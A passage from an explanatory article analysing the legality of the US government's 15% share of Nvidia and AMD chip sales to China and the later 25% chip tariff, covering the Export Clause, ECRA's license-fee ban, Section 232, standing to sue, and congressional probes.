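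A payment is voluntary only if a company can refuse it and still get the license. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, doubted that Nvidia and AMD had that choice. According to the center, Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed on the payment on August 6, 2025, and the Commerce Department approved the licenses two days later. The timing suggests Nvidia got its licenses by agreeing to pay.

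Later testimony complicates this account. On December 2, 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told members of Congress under oath that he had informed the administration that Nvidia would not pay the 15% because he saw no legal basis for it. This is according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026), which relays a report by the broadcaster MS NOW. Two House committees published the transcript on December 7, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026).

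If Nvidia refused and kept its licenses, the payment was less of a condition than Trump suggested, and the government would have had no agreement to enforce. A compulsory payment looks like the fee that ECRA forbids, but the government cannot insist on a voluntary one. AMD's position may have differed from Nvidia's, since Su said in December 2025 that AMD was prepared to pay.

### Taxes on exports and taxes that exporters pay

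The Export Clause reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." It limits Congress as well as the president, so new legislation could not authorize a charge that violates it. Congress could, however, repeal ECRA's fee ban.

The Supreme Court applies the Export Clause to taxes on exported goods and to taxes on steps closely tied to exporting them. It struck down a tax on export bills of lading, which carriers issue for the goods they ship, because every shipment needs one. It has also twice rejected taxes on marine insurance for export shipments.

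The later of those insurance cases, *United States v. IBM* (1996), shows how strict the rule is. The government had taxed premiums paid to foreign insurers, whether or not the insured goods were exports. It argued that the tax should stand because it did not single out exports, but the Court held that the tax could not apply to premiums for insuring goods on their way abroad.

Exporters still pay general taxes. The Court upheld an income tax on a corporation "chiefly engaged" in exporting because the tax fell on its entire net income rather than on goods in the course of export. AMD can therefore owe ordinary corporate income tax on its MI308 profits. The 15% share differs from that tax because, for AMD, it applies to one product sold to one country.

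The Court also allows a "user fee", a charge that compensates the government for services or benefits it supplies. The leading case, *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998), concerned a charge of 0.125% of the value of cargo, which Congress had imposed to pay for maintaining harbors. The Court held that, as applied to exports, the charge was a tax, not a user fee, because the value of cargo is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a harbor. For example, a container of chips may be worth more than a shipload of grain, but it does not need a deeper channel.

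The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* suggested that courts could strike down the deal, as they did the harbor charge. The 15% share resembles a user fee even less than the harbor charge did. On a $100 million shipment, the harbor charge would have been $125,000, while the 15% share is $15 million. The share also rises in proportion to the value of the order, but BIS's work on the license application does not.

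The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used a similar test in *Trafigura Trading v. United States*. It asked whether a charge depends on the quantity or value of the exports, and how closely the charge is connected with the government's services. Dong argues that the 15% share fails both parts of this test. ECRA would forbid even a fee that covered only the cost of reviewing applications.

A company's consent is also a weak defense. The Supreme Court has described the Export Clause as an exception to Congress's power to tax. If the government has no power to tax an export, a company's willingness to pay does not obviously create that power. The government would have to show that the payment was a gift or an ordinary contract, and Trump's account of the bargain makes that difficult.

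### Chips that never enter the United States

The government can better answer the Export Clause objection by arguing that a chip sent to China without entering the United States is not exported "from any State". Nvidia's H20 is made in Taiwan and can be shipped this way. The MI308 may well take a similar route, since AMD also relies on Asian manufacturers.

The Supreme Court has not directly decided whether the Export Clause covers goods shipped from outside the United States. According to Dong, some cases suggest that it protects only goods leaving American soil. That is also the most natural reading of the clause's words. The Export Clause objection to the 15% arrangement is therefore weaker than critics made it sound in August 2025.

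ECRA covers some products made abroad. Under the act, BIS can require a license for a foreign-made product that contains more than a minimal amount of American content, and the fee ban covers any license application under the act. If BIS can require a license for an MI308 made in Asia, the ban should apply to that license too.

### Whether the 25% tariff avoids the same objections

The 25% tariff changes both arguments. AMD's MI325X chips must pass through the United States for testing, so the government can collect the tariff under Section 232, the trade law on imports, rather than ECRA. But the chips now leave for China from American soil, so the reply that they aren't exported from the United States no longer holds.

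Defenders of the tariff can answer the ECRA objection by saying that the tariff is not connected with licenses because its scope is different. It might apply to some chips that stay in the United States, and it would not apply to an American-made chip exported to China. Opponents can respond that the tariff and the new licensing rule came out a day apart and covered the same chips. ECRA's phrase "in connection with" is broad, and the Congressional Research Service says it arguably also bars a license fee imposed under a different statute. Dong goes further and writes that the government merely moved the collection point from the licensing desk to customs.

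The proclamation exempts most domestic uses of these chips from the tariff, and the commerce secretary can add more exemptions, which weakens the scope argument. If customs records showed that importers had paid the tariff only on chips bound for China, the tariff would be hard to describe as anything but a charge for exporting them.

The same records would matter under the Export Clause. It helps the government that AMD would owe the tariff even if China later turned the chips away, as with a normal import duty. But without the testing rule, the chips would have little reason to enter the United States, so a court could reasonably see the tariff as a tax on goods already on their way to export. The government does not appear to have defended the tariff as a user fee, and a charge of 25% of a chip's value would be hard to defend as one.

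#### What Section 232 allows

Section 232 lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product that threatens national security, including by charging money. The Supreme Court approved import license fees under the law in 1976. *Learning Resources*, the decision that ended Trump's emergency tariffs, contrasted Section 232, which authorizes duties, with the emergency law, which does not. That contrast gives the chip tariff some support. The dispute is about whether this tariff adjusts imports.

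Trump's proclamation justified the tariff by citing U.S. dependence on foreign semiconductors. Critics reply that the tariff exempts nearly all the imports Americans depend on and applies to those only passing through the country. The Congressional Research Service writes that, on this view, the administration is "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when the law authorizes imposing tariffs to adjust imports.

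Supporters can answer that the tariff encourages domestic production, because a company could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States. They can also defend the exemptions as a way to avoid raising costs for American AI companies. Courts have traditionally given presidents some leeway under tariff laws, but they may give less after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

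The production argument is reasonable in principle, but the tariff is an odd way to pursue that goal because it covers a very narrow range of chips. It gives companies no reason to move production of the far larger number they sell to American data centers.

Courts have ruled against other Trump tariffs. On the day of the *Learning Resources* decision, Trump announced a 10% tariff on nearly all imports under a different trade law. The Court of International Trade held it illegal in May, according to a complaint by Massachusetts and other plaintiffs, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold in June. Neither case decides how much power Section 232 gives the president.

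### Who could sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means an injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling could remedy. Nvidia and AMD would have the simplest claim to standing if they paid, but they have little reason to sue. If a court struck down the payment, the government could then deny the licenses, and for AMD, paying 15% of its MI308 revenue would be much cheaper than losing the sales. Former White House official Peter Harrell told Export Compliance Daily that he did not expect either company to sue, but that other exporters eventually would if such fees became routine.

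Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs:

- Huawei and other chipmakers that compete with Nvidia and AMD in China
- cloud companies that could lose Chinese customers who now buy their own chips
- American AI companies whose Chinese rivals get more computing power
- customers elsewhere who face higher prices or longer waits for chips
- companies that compete for space at the same Taiwanese factories
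- Chinese buyers who bear part of the cost
- states that collect less corporate tax because the payment reduces a chipmaker's income

Most of these plaintiffs would object to the sales, not the payment. They would have to show that the government would have refused the licenses without the money. Otherwise, a court could cancel the payment and the chips would still go to China, which would not help a cloud company that had lost customers there. Trump's remarks support a link between the payment and the licenses, but Teter's testimony weakens it for the H20, because Nvidia apparently had licenses and refused to pay.

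States and Chinese buyers avoid this difficulty because the payment itself would cost them money. A state's loss could be small. If AMD had paid the $58.5 million at issue on its late-2025 MI308 sales, a state with an 8% corporate tax and a tenth of AMD's sales would have lost about $470,000 in tax revenue. A state would also have to show that AMD had paid something. Chinese buyers are unlikely to risk their supply of chips by suing.

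ECRA also exempts most BIS decisions from the usual form of court review, though constitutional claims do not face the same barrier. Dong argues that judges can also step in when an agency plainly breaks a "clear and mandatory" prohibition, and that the fee ban is one. That argument seems easier to make against a direct 15% charge than against a tariff whose connection with licensing is in dispute.

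On January 14, 2026, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company, not the government, in Delaware for records of its agreements to pay the Commerce Department, according to *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026). They cited possible conflicts of interest and argued that ECRA prohibits the government from requiring such payments, but they did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement. Shareholders often seek records this way before deciding whether to sue a company's directors. No outcome appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

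In March 2026, an Intel investor sued the company's chief executive and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, seeking money over the sale of a 10% stake in Intel to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026). AMD's directors could face similar claims if they approved a payment the company did not owe.

### Objections in Congress

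Members of Congress from both parties questioned the 15% arrangement in August 2025. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said he had questions about its legal basis. On September 11, fifteen House Democrats wrote to Trump that the arrangement was unlawful (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025). They cited the Export Clause, the *IBM* decision and ECRA's fee ban, and compared the payment to a "mafia-style shake-down". They asked Trump to reverse the arrangement and send officials to explain it. Trump announced the 25% charge three months later.

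A House bill, H.R. 6875, would take most of these decisions away from the president by generally prohibiting licenses for certain chips to China and other "countries of concern" unless Congress approved each one by joint resolution. It was still a bill in March 2026, and BIS kept approving licenses on its own authority through May. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

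Democrats gained more influence over the issue late in 2026. On November 12, the party's senior members on the two congressional tax committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. After Teter's interview, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Teter had considered the government's share of H20 sales illegal and that Nvidia had used a workaround for the H200, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). "Workaround" is an opponent's description of the tariff, but it fits the order of events.

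Meeks, who is due to become the committee's chairman, told ABC News in *‘This is only the beginning’* (2026) that he would continue the Nvidia inquiry. He expects more hearings in January 2027.
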